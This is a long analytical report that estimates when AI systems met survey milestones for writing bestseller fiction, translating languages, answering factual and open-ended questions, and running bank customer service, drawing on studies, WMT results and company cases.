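Each date except the last is the model's release date, because the model could write the essays before anyone marked them. November 2022 is the best choice. The surveys counted a milestone as met once a lab was less than a year away from such a system, so the earliest defensible date is about November 2021. The latest is March 2023, for a reader who gives more weight to the teacher's 9 out of 20 than to the Durham marks. May 2020 relies on one hand-picked essay, and 2025 relies on a reading of the milestone that the 2016 respondents are unlikely to have had in mind.

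### What "good enough" means for a bestseller

For the fiction milestone, AI must write a story of any length that is "good enough to make it" onto the *New York Times* bestseller list. Books reach the list through sales, which depend on the author's fame, the publisher's marketing and luck as well as the writing, so many novels that never reach it are as good as ones that do. An AI novel could therefore be good enough to meet the milestone without selling any copies, provided readers would like it as much as the weaker books on the list. Reaching the list would still be strong evidence that a novel was good enough.

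AI also has to write the book, so a novelist who uses a chatbot for research or to tidy sentences hasn't shown that a machine can write a bestseller. It is harder to judge a book when a person plans the plot, prompts for each scene, and selects and edits the results.

The milestone doesn't require anyone to disclose that AI wrote the book. Authors have reason not to, since publishers have dropped books over undisclosed AI use. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, reports that Coral Hart has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names. She advises other authors not to disclose that they use it. If enough authors follow that advice, an AI novel could reach the list without anyone being able to confirm it.

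### Fiction in blind comparisons

Fiction was GPT-3's worst subject in the EduRef test. Its story failed, while the students' grades ranged from A to D+. According to TNW, GPT-3 didn't produce a story until the project manager started it off with "Once upon a time".

By 2025, whether readers preferred AI writing depended on how researchers had prepared the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues had AI and writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors, then asked readers to compare the passages without telling them which were AI's. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the AI worked from ordinary prompts, while other readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers trained the model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality, and the other readers' preferences shifted in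 the same direction.

This is good evidence about prose but much weaker evidence about novels. The passages were at most 450 words long, and an 80,000-word novel is nearly 180 times that length. A bestseller has to keep its characters consistent and its plot moving over that length, which a comparison of short passages can't test. Imitating prize-winning stylists may also require better sentences than writing a bestseller does, since many bestsellers have plain prose. For this milestone, the opinions of ordinary readers matter more than those of experts.

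### Suspected AI novels in 2025 and 2026

Publishers' decisions provide some evidence about whole books. Fourteen publishers bid for the US rights to *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, and a Macmillan imprint won with an offer of more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in July after Falade's agents withdrew their support because of concerns about AI, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026). Falade says he used AI only for research. If AI wrote the book, the bidding would be close to a blind test of "good enough", because fourteen publishers thought the novel was worth buying without knowing that AI had written it.

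Other disputed books raise the same difficulty:

- *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, was popular on social media before Hachette published it in Britain. Charles (2026), in *Your Favorite New Thriller Might Have Been Written by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a detector rated it 78% AI-generated and that Hachette then discontinued the British edition and cancelled the American one. Ballard denies using AI herself and blames an editor.
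- The Canadian publisher Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien, the author of a prize-winning novel, after an outside analysis found traces of AI in the metadata of some files. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) adds that Boréal couldn't establish how he had used AI and thought there might never be a definite answer. The German publisher Rowohlt later cancelled its edition.
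- Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denies that AI wrote her novel *Wild Horse Country* and says she has drafts and handwritten notes to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

*Daggermouth*, a romance set in a surveillance state, is the most relevant case because of its sales. Annabaa's *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, an Arabic translation of an article by Will Oremus in *The Atlantic*, reports that the book spent months on *USA Today*'s bestseller list. In February 2026, Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and its sequel. The book was the most popular of thousands of self-published e-books in which researchers had identified substantial AI-generated text. But *USA Today*'s list has 150 places and the *New York Times*'s main fiction lists have 15, so a book can do well on *USA Today*'s list without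 reaching the *Times*'s.

A detector is also less reliable for a bestseller than its overall error rate suggests. The researchers ran a random sample of more than 14,000 Kindle books through a detector called Pangram, which flagged one in five as containing more than 25% AI text. As an illustration, if it wrongly flags 1% of human-written books, about 110 of the 2,800 flagged books, or 4%, would be human work. But AI books usually sell very few copies. If human-written books are twenty times as likely to become popular, nearly half of the popular books on the flagged list would be human work. The true figures could be better or worse, but a positive result for a very popular book needs support from drafts, files or an admission. Even a correct positive result would show only that the book contains AI text, not that AI created the story.

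The Week cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found AI-generated text in about half of Amazon's new books from 2025, up from 23% two years earlier. If AI could easily write novels good enough for the list, one might expect more hits among so many books. But many of them are hasty imitations of existing titles by people hoping for quick money, so their failure is poor evidence about what a leading lab could do in a year of trying.

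As of December 2026, the bestseller milestone is unresolved. None of these cases is a *New York Times* bestseller that AI demonstrably wrote, so the milestone is unmet for anyone who requires one. But the survey's own test is about what a lab could do, and AI may well have met it. The 2025 comparisons show that suitably trained models can beat skilled writers over a page, and *Daggermouth* would put the date no later than early 2026 if AI did write most of it. It is still unclear whether AI can keep that quality up for a whole novel. A publisher could settle this by openly commissioning an AI-written novel and giving it to ordinary readers alongside current bestsellers, without telling them which was which.

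## Judging the translation milestones

A leading lab could probably translate as well as an untrained bilingual by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Good evidence for all three languages named in the main translation milestone came only with 2025 systems. Nobody has directly tested the two harder translation milestones.

### The three wordings

The main milestone sets a low standard of quality, because the machine is compared with someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, and who may write stiff sentences or miss the usual term for something. The standard for breadth is much higher, because the machine has to manage most popular languages, among which Grace and colleagues name difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Failure in a language with few speakers doesn't count against it.

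The second milestone is to translate a text from a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of human experts could. The machine has one document in both languages to work from, like the Rosetta Stone. The language is difficult, but every word of the text appears somewhere in that document.

The third milestone is to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from an unlimited supply of films with subtitles in that language. The system may also learn from ordinary training data for other languages. The wording doesn't specify how good the translation must be.

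### How translations get their scores

The largest regular comparison of machine and human translation takes place at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Under its older method, raters scored each translation out of 100, and some of them were crowd workers who compared it with a reference translation without seeing the original. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference and to favor literal machine output. WMT now uses professional translators who can read the source.

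Professionals usually mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they label each error by type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. If a major error adds five points and a minor error one, a passage with two major and three minor errors scores 13, and lower is better. WMT now mostly uses a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters highlight major and minor errors and then score the passage out of 100. A score of 66 means most of the meaning has survived.

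The choice of raters and scoring method can change whether a human or a machine translation ranks first. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators re-rate part of WMT's 2024 English–Russian test, comparing a human translation with seven leading systems. The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, against 34 seconds for the original raters, and found seven times as many errors. The human translation came narrowly first when the team averaged the professionals' scores for accuracy and fluency, but third when it added up the errors they had marked in the same passages. In WMT's original ratings, the human translation came third on scores and first on errors.

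Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy but still write less fluently. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose own system finished in the middle of the field, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

Programs can score far more text than people can, but they are poor at telling good translations apart. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight translations of each text from the 2025 conference and checked whether standard metrics could pick the one that people had rated highest. The metrics picked it 11% to 18% of the time, depending on the metric and the language, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Chatbots acting as judges did better, reaching 22% for Chinese and 37% for Russian.

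Metrics can also miss gross failures. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used metrics to choose among many machine translations of 3,277 documents, and about 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that were supposed to be translated into Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian. A high automatic score is therefore weak evidence that a system has met any of the milestones.

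### The 2018 dispute over human parity

In March 2018, less than two years after the first survey, Microsoft researchers announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese–English news. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations, which bilingual crowd workers rated one sentence at a time.

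Two groups challenged this within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the human translation. On accuracy, the professionals had no significant preference when judging single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when judging whole documents. On fluency, they preferred the human translation in both cases. Some errors are visible only in context, such as a company's name changing from one paragraph to the next.

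Toral and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), found another problem in the test texts. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

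The replies overturned the claim that Microsoft's system matched professional translators, and WMT later addressed their main points by testing whole documents, using professional raters and choosing texts originally written in the source language. But neither reply compared the system with an amateur translator, so it could have lost to professionals and still met the milestone's standard of quality on the texts tested. The milestone remains open in 2018 mainly because the evidence covered only one kind of text and one pair of languages.

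### WMT results since 2024

By 2024, machines were close to professionals in most of the languages WMT tested. The figures in the table come from Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Each cell gives the professional translation's score, followed by the highest-scoring machine's.

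| Languages | 2024: professional / machine | 2025: professional / machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Czech | 92.9 / 91.6 | 84.5 / 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 89.4 / 89.6 | 82.1 / 88.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | not tested | 78.5 / 77.0 |
| English to Spanish | 95.3 / 93.4 | not tested |
| English to Hindi | 88.5 / 91.3 | not tested |
| English to Russian | 89.2 / 89.1 | 70.5 / 83.4 |
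| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 / 90.5 | 87.3 / 90.3 |
| English to Japanese | 91.8 / 91.1 | 89.2 / 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 93.1 / 84.3 | 87.5 / 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | not tested | 83.1 / 78.8 |
| English to Serbian | not tested | 88.7 / 94.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | not tested | 92.6 / 94.9 |
| English to Maasai | not tested | 9.6 / 9.8 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.7 / 93.0 | 90.1 / 92.9 |
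| Czech to German | not tested | 82.8 / 90.7 |
| English to German (MQM) | −2.0 / −1.6 | not tested |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −1.5 / −1.4 | −3.5 / −4.4 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | not tested | −1.9 / −2.5 |

In the MQM rows, scores closer to zero are better. Scores can't be compared across years or languages because the texts and raters differed, and in 2025 the organisers deliberately chose harder texts.

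WMT puts systems in the same group when the ratings can't reliably separate them. In 2024, the professional translation was in the top group for 8 of 11 language pairs, according to the results tables (the paper's summary gives seven). In 2025, it was in the top group for 6 of the 15 pairs that included a human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with or ahead of the professionals for ten of those 15. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations, which agencies supplied, may have contained errors and that raters' style preferences may have affected the ranking.

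The rows for Czech, Chinese and Arabic matter most for the milestone. The best machines were about level with the professional in Czech and Chinese in 2024 and ahead in 2025, although a single rater judged all the Czech in 2025. In Egyptian Arabic the professional scored higher, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came within two points. Other systems did far worse, many of them probably because they tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. One of these, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on the automatic metrics, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100.

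Equal scores can also mean that both translations are bad. The machine that outscored the professional in Maasai got only 9.8 out of 100, and the four raters hardly agreed with one another. Maasai isn't a popular language, so this doesn't affect the milestone. Human raters judged no French, Portuguese or Bengali translations in either year, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Machines are probably not much worse at French than at Czech, but Bengali is less certain.

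The texts covered news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech, a fair sample of everyday writing. Speech was hardest in both years, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Fiction got the highest marks in 2025, but a correct translation that has lost the author's voice may still score well when scoring is based on marking errors. In a special test of English–Hindi translation in 2024, all 16 systems struggled with legal and technical writing, poetry and conversation. An untrained bilingual would probably struggle with a contract or a poem too, so these results don't show that the milestone was unmet.

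The 2026 round adds little on this question, because fewer of its language pairs allow a comparison with an unaided human. WMT (2026) planned to test 23 pairs, many of them with no human translation, and encouraged translators to start from machine output for the rest. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave these post-edited versions an average rank of 1.3, while translations written from scratch by people averaged 13.3. The gap might mean that machines now comfortably beat unaided professionals, or that the judge penalizes the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch. The paper leaves this question to the human ratings. Kanojia and colleagues had those ratings, but used them to compare machine translations with one another.

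### Amateurs and professionals

Almost all of this evidence uses the wrong baseline. WMT compares machines with professional translators, as Microsoft and its critics did, but the milestone's baseline is a bilingual amateur. The closest thing to a test against amateurs is informal. Levermore, who ruled the main milestone unmet in early 2023, asked three bilingual friends, two of them with no training in translation, and all three thought they could translate web pages better than AI. But people are poor judges of their own work, and nobody ran a blind comparison.

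If a machine matches a competent professional, it has almost certainly matched an amateur as well. If it loses, the result is weak evidence of how it compares with an amateur, unless the gap is so large that an amateur would score between the two. In Icelandic the gap was about ten points in 2025, so an amateur might well have beaten the machine. In Egyptian Arabic, an amateur would have had to come within two points of a professional to beat the machine.

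*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan and colleagues, 2024) came nearer to the milestone's standard by comparing GPT-4 with junior and more senior translators. They translated news, technology and biomedical texts between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and more than the senior ones, and it was weaker in languages with less training data. Junior translators have more practice than the milestone's amateur, so GPT-4 probably exceeded the required quality in the tested languages with more training data.

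Results from the 2024 conference support this for more languages. GPT-4 scored within about five points of the professional translator in eight of the nine language pairs marked out of 100, including Czech and Chinese. The exception was Icelandic, where it was 27 points behind. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 since March 2023, so the version in the test may have been better than the original.

In *Transforming machine translation* (2020), Popel and colleagues tested a system that translates English news into Czech. Raters who could see the context judged its translations less fluent than a professional agency's but better at preserving the meaning. Popov and colleagues found the same pattern years later in Russian. For translating news into Czech, one could defend a much earlier date of about 2018, when the team first entered the system at WMT, but the milestone requires far more than that.

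### A new language from one document

The best evidence on the Rosetta Stone milestone comes from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 using chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

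The models in that test could take in only parts of the book at a time. In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once. Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner had. It was still worse than the learner at translating from Kalamang into English, the direction the milestone requires.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested whether Gemini had learned Kalamang from the book's explanations of its grammar. They separated the explanations from the book's translated example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the example sentences. A small conventional translation model trained on those sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

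This weakens the claim that models can study a language as a linguist would. But it makes the Kalamang tests more relevant to the milestone, because the models were able to use parallel text, which is all a Rosetta Stone provides.

The human standard is a more serious mismatch. The milestone requires the machine to equal a team of experts, who could spend months working out the grammar and checking one another's guesses, whereas the Kalamang tests used one learner. But the milestone also guarantees that every word of the new text appears in the bilingual document, which would make the task easier for both the machine and the experts.

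Models have improved a lot since 2024, and today's best systems may well be able to do this. But a new high score on Kalamang wouldn't prove it, because the grammar has been public for years and a recent model may have seen it in training. A convincing test would need a language with no published material and a team of linguists working from the same document as the model.

### Speech from subtitled films

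The film milestone is hard to judge partly because its wording is ambiguous. The most natural reading is that both the speech and the subtitles are in the new language, so the films show how people speak and write it but contain no translations. English subtitles would make the task much easier by translating each line. Some respondents may have imagined that version, although the wording doesn't really allow it.

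On the natural reading, a lab could split the task in two. It would first train a system to turn speech into text, using the subtitles as transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in September 2022, to do this with 680,000 hours of audio and matching text from the internet. The lab would then need to translate the text without any translated sentences in that language to train on.

Google had done something very close to this by May 2022, when it added 24 languages to Google Translate using a model trained on only untranslated text in them. The model had learned to translate from examples in other languages and applied this to the new ones. The milestone allows both kinds of data, since it explicitly permits training data for other languages and its unlimited films would supply unlimited untranslated text.

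Nobody seems to have combined them under the milestone's conditions. Errors in the transcript would carry over into the translation, and WMT's results show that speech is difficult even in languages with plenty of data. Google also admitted that its translations into the new languages were imperfect, and a language unrelated to any other would probably be harder. Whether the result would count depends on how good the translation has to be. A rough but useful one was probably feasible in 2022, but there is no evidence either way about one as good as a bilingual person's.

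### Dates for the three milestones

The earliest dates below allow for the year's leeway in the surveys' test of feasibility.

| Milestone | Earliest defensible date | Best-supported date | Latest defensible date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | March 2022 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | April 2025 (GPT-4.1) |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual document | February 2023 | Unresolved | Still unmet |
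| Translate speech, learning from subtitled films | May 2021 | Unresolved, but probably 2022 for rough translation | Still unmet |

Dating the main milestone to March 2023 means accepting that a model equal to junior translators in some major languages could also match amateurs in most others. If human ratings are required in all three named languages, the date moves to April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1. At that year's conference, it scored 1.9 points above the professional translator in Chinese, 1.5 below in Egyptian Arabic and 3.7 below in Czech. A later date would be right only if amateurs were nearly as good as professionals.

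The case for the earliest Rosetta Stone date is much weaker. It depends on counting back a year from Gemini 1.5 Pro, treating one learner as equal to a team of experts, and overlooking the model's poorer results when translating into English. It is better to call this milestone unresolved for now. The early date for the film milestone has stronger support, because the wording sets no standard of quality and Google had already solved the harder half of the problem.

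## Judging the question-answering and conversation milestones

By the end of 2022, AI could give good answers to questions that have no settled answer. By 2025, it could probably look up simple facts more reliably than a person with a search engine. It is still unclear whether AI can run a bank's phone line as well as human staff, mainly because nobody has published a comparison of the two.

### The three kinds of question

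For the factoid milestone, Grace and colleagues require the machine to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert on the topic who has internet access, using answers it finds on the internet. Their example questions are which substance makes oleander poisonous and how many species of lizard live in Great Britain.

The open-ended milestone sets the same standard for factual questions that need some explanation, such as what it means if the lights dim when you turn on the microwave, or when home insurance covers a new roof.

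The standard is much lower for questions that have no definite correct answer, such as what causes the demographic transition (the fall in death and birth rates as countries develop) or how safe it is to see a chiropractor. The machine only has to give "good answers", not beat anyone, and the wording doesn't mention the internet.

### "Any" and "better than an expert"

"Any" more naturally means that the question can be about any subject, so a system that is excellent on chemistry but hopeless on insurance would fail. The word can't sensibly mean that the machine never makes a mistake, because the standard is an expert and experts make mistakes too.

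"Better than an expert" is harder to apply. An expert with internet access will almost certainly get the oleander question right, so a machine can at best tie on that question. It can only be better by making fewer mistakes over many questions. If experts get 2% of easy questions wrong and the machine gets 1% wrong, each side would have to answer about 2,300 questions for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody seems to have run a test of that size against experts.

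Even the sample questions, such as the one about how many lizard species Britain has, are less simple than they look. Britain has three native species if you count the legless slow worm, and a few more if you count introduced ones. A machine that answers only "three" might match the answer key but be less helpful than a zoologist.

Expertise probably matters more for the open-ended questions. Anyone can look up a plant toxin, so a careful non-expert can reasonably replace an expert in a test of factoids. But an electrician knows when dimming lights mean dangerous wiring, and may notice that the top search result is wrong.

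### WebGPT

In June 2022, the month the second AI Impacts survey opened, Zhang and colleagues wrote that recent language models might already be able to answer factoid questions well enough to meet the milestone, but they knew of nobody who had tested this. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), published six months earlier, provided the closest evidence. It described a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to answer questions by searching the web.

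WebGPT used a text-only browser. At each step it received a summary of the question, the current page and its actions so far, and it replied with one command, such as to search Bing, follow a link or save a quotation. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on the quotations, with references.

OpenAI's contractors produced about 6,000 examples of this process for the model to imitate. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The strongest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and gave the one the second model ranked highest.

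Nearly all the training questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On new questions from the forum, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' 56% of the time, counting ties as half, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The best earlier system that Nakano and colleagues cite scored 23% against the Reddit answers.

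The comparison with the contractors is the fairer of the two. Both sides used the same browser, wrote in a similar style and gave references that the raters could check. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI removed WebGPT's references, which made false statements harder to spot. Many questions on the forum also get only a few low-effort answers. The contractors weren't experts on the topics, though, so the 56% means that WebGPT was about as good as a careful non-expert with internet access, which falls short of the milestone.

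WebGPT did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, while people in the original study gave true answers to 94% of the questions. When asked whether a wish made after a dream would succeed, WebGPT drew on an unreliable website and answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect it struggled because these questions were unlike those it had trained on, which matters for a milestone that covers any subject.

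WebGPT also had two weaknesses on questions without a definite answer. It usually accepted a question's assumptions, so someone who asked why chiropractors are dangerous might have got a different picture from someone who asked why they are safe. And it had a command for skipping a question as controversial.

### ChatGPT and the first search chatbots

ChatGPT couldn't search the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022, so it couldn't meet the two milestones that require answers from the internet. But under the surveys' test, a milestone is met once a lab could build such a system within a year, and OpenAI had already built a model that could browse the web. Microsoft combined chat and web search in February 2023, when it added a chatbot running on an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing.

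*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (2023) provides some of the best evidence on ChatGPT's answers. In December 2022, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Health professionals, who didn't know which answers were ChatGPT's, preferred them in 79% of their evaluations. They rated 79% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'.

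The doctors were volunteers, though, and their answers averaged 52 words against ChatGPT's 211. A doctor with an hour and a search engine would have done much better, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT could beat an expert who was trying hard. It is much stronger evidence for the milestone on questions without a definite answer, because that milestone only requires good answers and its question about chiropractors is much like those in the study.

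Sources supported the claims of early search chatbots less often than WebGPT's results might suggest. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang checked the answers of Bing's chatbot and three competitors. On average, the cited pages fully supported only 52% of the sentences. An unsupported sentence can still be true, so the other 48% weren't necessarily errors. But if a system often adds claims from memory to what it has found, it is hard to call it more reliable than an expert who has read the same pages.

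### Tests with and without the internet

Many well-known tests of factual accuracy don't let the model search. They measure what it can recall and whether it says so when it can't answer, and the milestone covers neither.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, shows how much difference this makes. Its 4,326 short questions each have a single correct answer, and OpenAI chose ones that its earlier models tended to get wrong. Without internet access, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38% right, got 61% wrong and declined to answer 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right, at 29%, but it declined 35% and got only 36% wrong. When GPT-4o lacked the answer, it almost always guessed. That is a serious fault in a chatbot that people rely on, but an expert who didn't know the answer would look it up.

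In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. OpenAI had asked a person who hadn't seen the answers to do 1,000 of the questions, and 94% of that person's answers matched the key. By September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had scored 97% with search. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the answers in its key are wrong or disputable, so a perfect system would score about 97%.

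This is the closest thing to a direct test of the factoid milestone. The person was not an expert on each topic, but that matters little for questions of this kind. A bigger concern is that the questions and answers have been public since 2024, so a model may have seen them in training or found them with a search. However, the questions were harder than "easily Googleable" suggests, because OpenAI had selected them to make models fail.

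### Questions about the news

AI assistants look much worse in audits by news organisations. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious problems with sourcing in 31% and major problems with accuracy, such as outdated information, in 20%. When asked who the Pope was, some assistants named Francis weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him.

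The question about the Pope is the kind of factoid the milestone covers, and no expert with internet access would have got it wrong. But the 45% is not comparable with the SimpleQA scores, because the journalists counted missing context and poor attribution as well as errors. They also had no expert answers to mark for comparison, and an expert answering in the few seconds a chatbot takes might have had many problems too.

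The broadcasters also tested the free versions that most people use. That was right for a study of what the public reads, but free versions are often cheaper models that search less. The milestone depends on the best system a rich lab could build, with no limit on searches. The audit shows that companies were offering unreliable products in mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about what they could have built.

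The evidence puts the factoid milestone at September 2025, although a more lenient reader could choose a date as early as 2022. The open-ended milestone has an earlier but less certain date, February 2023. Machines reached the milestone with harder questions first because people judge explanations partly on clarity and completeness, where chatbots quickly overtook most human writers, whereas a factoid answer is either right or wrong and a person with a search engine is nearly always right.

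### Transcribing speech and reading aloud

A machine that answers a bank's phone has to understand callers and speak to them, and the surveys had a separate milestone for each ability. The first requires a machine to transcribe speech in various accents, with background noise, as well as a typical person can. The second requires it to read a written passage aloud in a recording that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor's.

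Transcription was probably feasible by September 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper. On a sample of 25 recordings, OpenAI found that professional human transcribers made only slightly fewer errors than Whisper. The milestone requires matching a typical person, who would do worse than a professional. Patman and Chodroff tested the noise requirement in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (2024) and found that the large version of Whisper beat British listeners in every condition except background pub noise. Their test didn't cover a wide range of accents, so a strict reader could still ask for more evidence.

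The reading-aloud milestone is harder to judge because the machine has to fool an expert listener. In *NaturalSpeech* (2022), Tan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that listeners had no significant preference between their system and recordings of a human reader. But they tested single sentences, and the human was a volunteer audiobook reader, whereas a voice actor has to keep the right tone through a whole passage. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues found that ordinary listeners judged 58% of AI copies of real people's voices to be human, compared with 62% of the real recordings. The gap is small, but an expert such as an audio engineer might have told them apart more often.

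### What the phone-banking milestone requires

None of the surveys from 2016 to 2023 asked when a machine would pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The nearest milestone is phone banking, where the machine must provide the service as well as human operators, "without annoying customers more than humans". The service includes "many one-off tasks", such as helping a customer order a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website. Grace and colleagues used the same wording in 2023 as in 2016.

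The one-off tasks make this difficult. Banks have long had automated lines that read out a balance, but a machine that handled the ten most common requests perfectly would still fail if it left everything else to people. A successful machine also has to change records in the bank's systems without mistakes and refuse fraudsters who sound like customers.

The condition about annoyance doesn't specify whether customers know they are talking to a machine. This matters because some customers dislike talking to any machine, however good it is. If they know, the machine could solve their problem faster than a person would and still annoy them more. The condition does at least set a realistic standard, because human operators also annoy customers by putting them on hold and transferring them to the wrong department.

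Technical progress in 2024 removed one obvious source of annoyance, the delay before a spoken reply. OpenAI's earlier voice system took 5.4 seconds on average to reply when it used GPT-4, because it converted speech to text and back. GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, processed sound directly and replied in about a third of a second, close to the normal gap in human conversation.

In 2024 Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service, published τ-bench, which tests whether a machine can do customer service work. A language model plays a customer, and the system under test has to solve the customer's problem by changing a company's records while following its rules. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each retail task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter of them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, completed 97% of the telecoms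 tasks in a later version of the test, but 81% of the retail tasks and 63% of the airline ones. The conversations were typed, and there is no score for human staff, who also break rules and enter the wrong details.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In the best-known attempt to replace bank operators, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) told the union in July 2025 that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, it planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line. The bank reversed the decision in August and offered the staff a choice between staying and taking voluntary redundancy.

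Commonwealth Bank and the Finance Sector Union disagreed about whether the bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank's figure was a fall of about 2,000 calls a week. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* says the bot had already caused this fall, while The Market Online says the bank expected it to. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* calls the claim "an outright lie". Union members reported that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union also complains that the bank refused to be open about call volumes, and it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

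Both accounts could be partly true. If more customers were calling for other reasons, the bot could have handled 2,000 calls a week while staff still got busier. But the cuts look hard to justify on the bank's own figure. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per person per working day, and each call would have had to take around 50 minutes to fill a normal shift. A drop of that size would have freed up far fewer than 45 people, though the bank may have expected the bot to take over many more calls later.

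Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank confirmed it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. But the bank didn't publish how often the bot solved a caller's problem or how customers felt about it, which are the figures the milestone depends on. CBA's experience shows that one voice bot couldn't replace 45 people in 2025. Because CBA isn't a leading AI lab, this tells us little about what OpenAI or Google could have built in a year of trying.

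### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, had much more success, although its assistant answered typed messages, not phone calls. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, they contacted Klarna again about the same problem 25% less often, and the average time to solve a problem fell from 11 minutes to under two.

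These figures don't compare the assistant with human staff on the same questions, so they may not meet the milestone's standard even though they appear to. If the assistant got the easier two-thirds of the chats, the staff were left with the hardest third, where customers are more likely to be unhappy and problems take longer. Equal satisfaction could then mean that the assistant did worse than a person would have on the same questions. A fair test would assign customers to a person or a machine at random.

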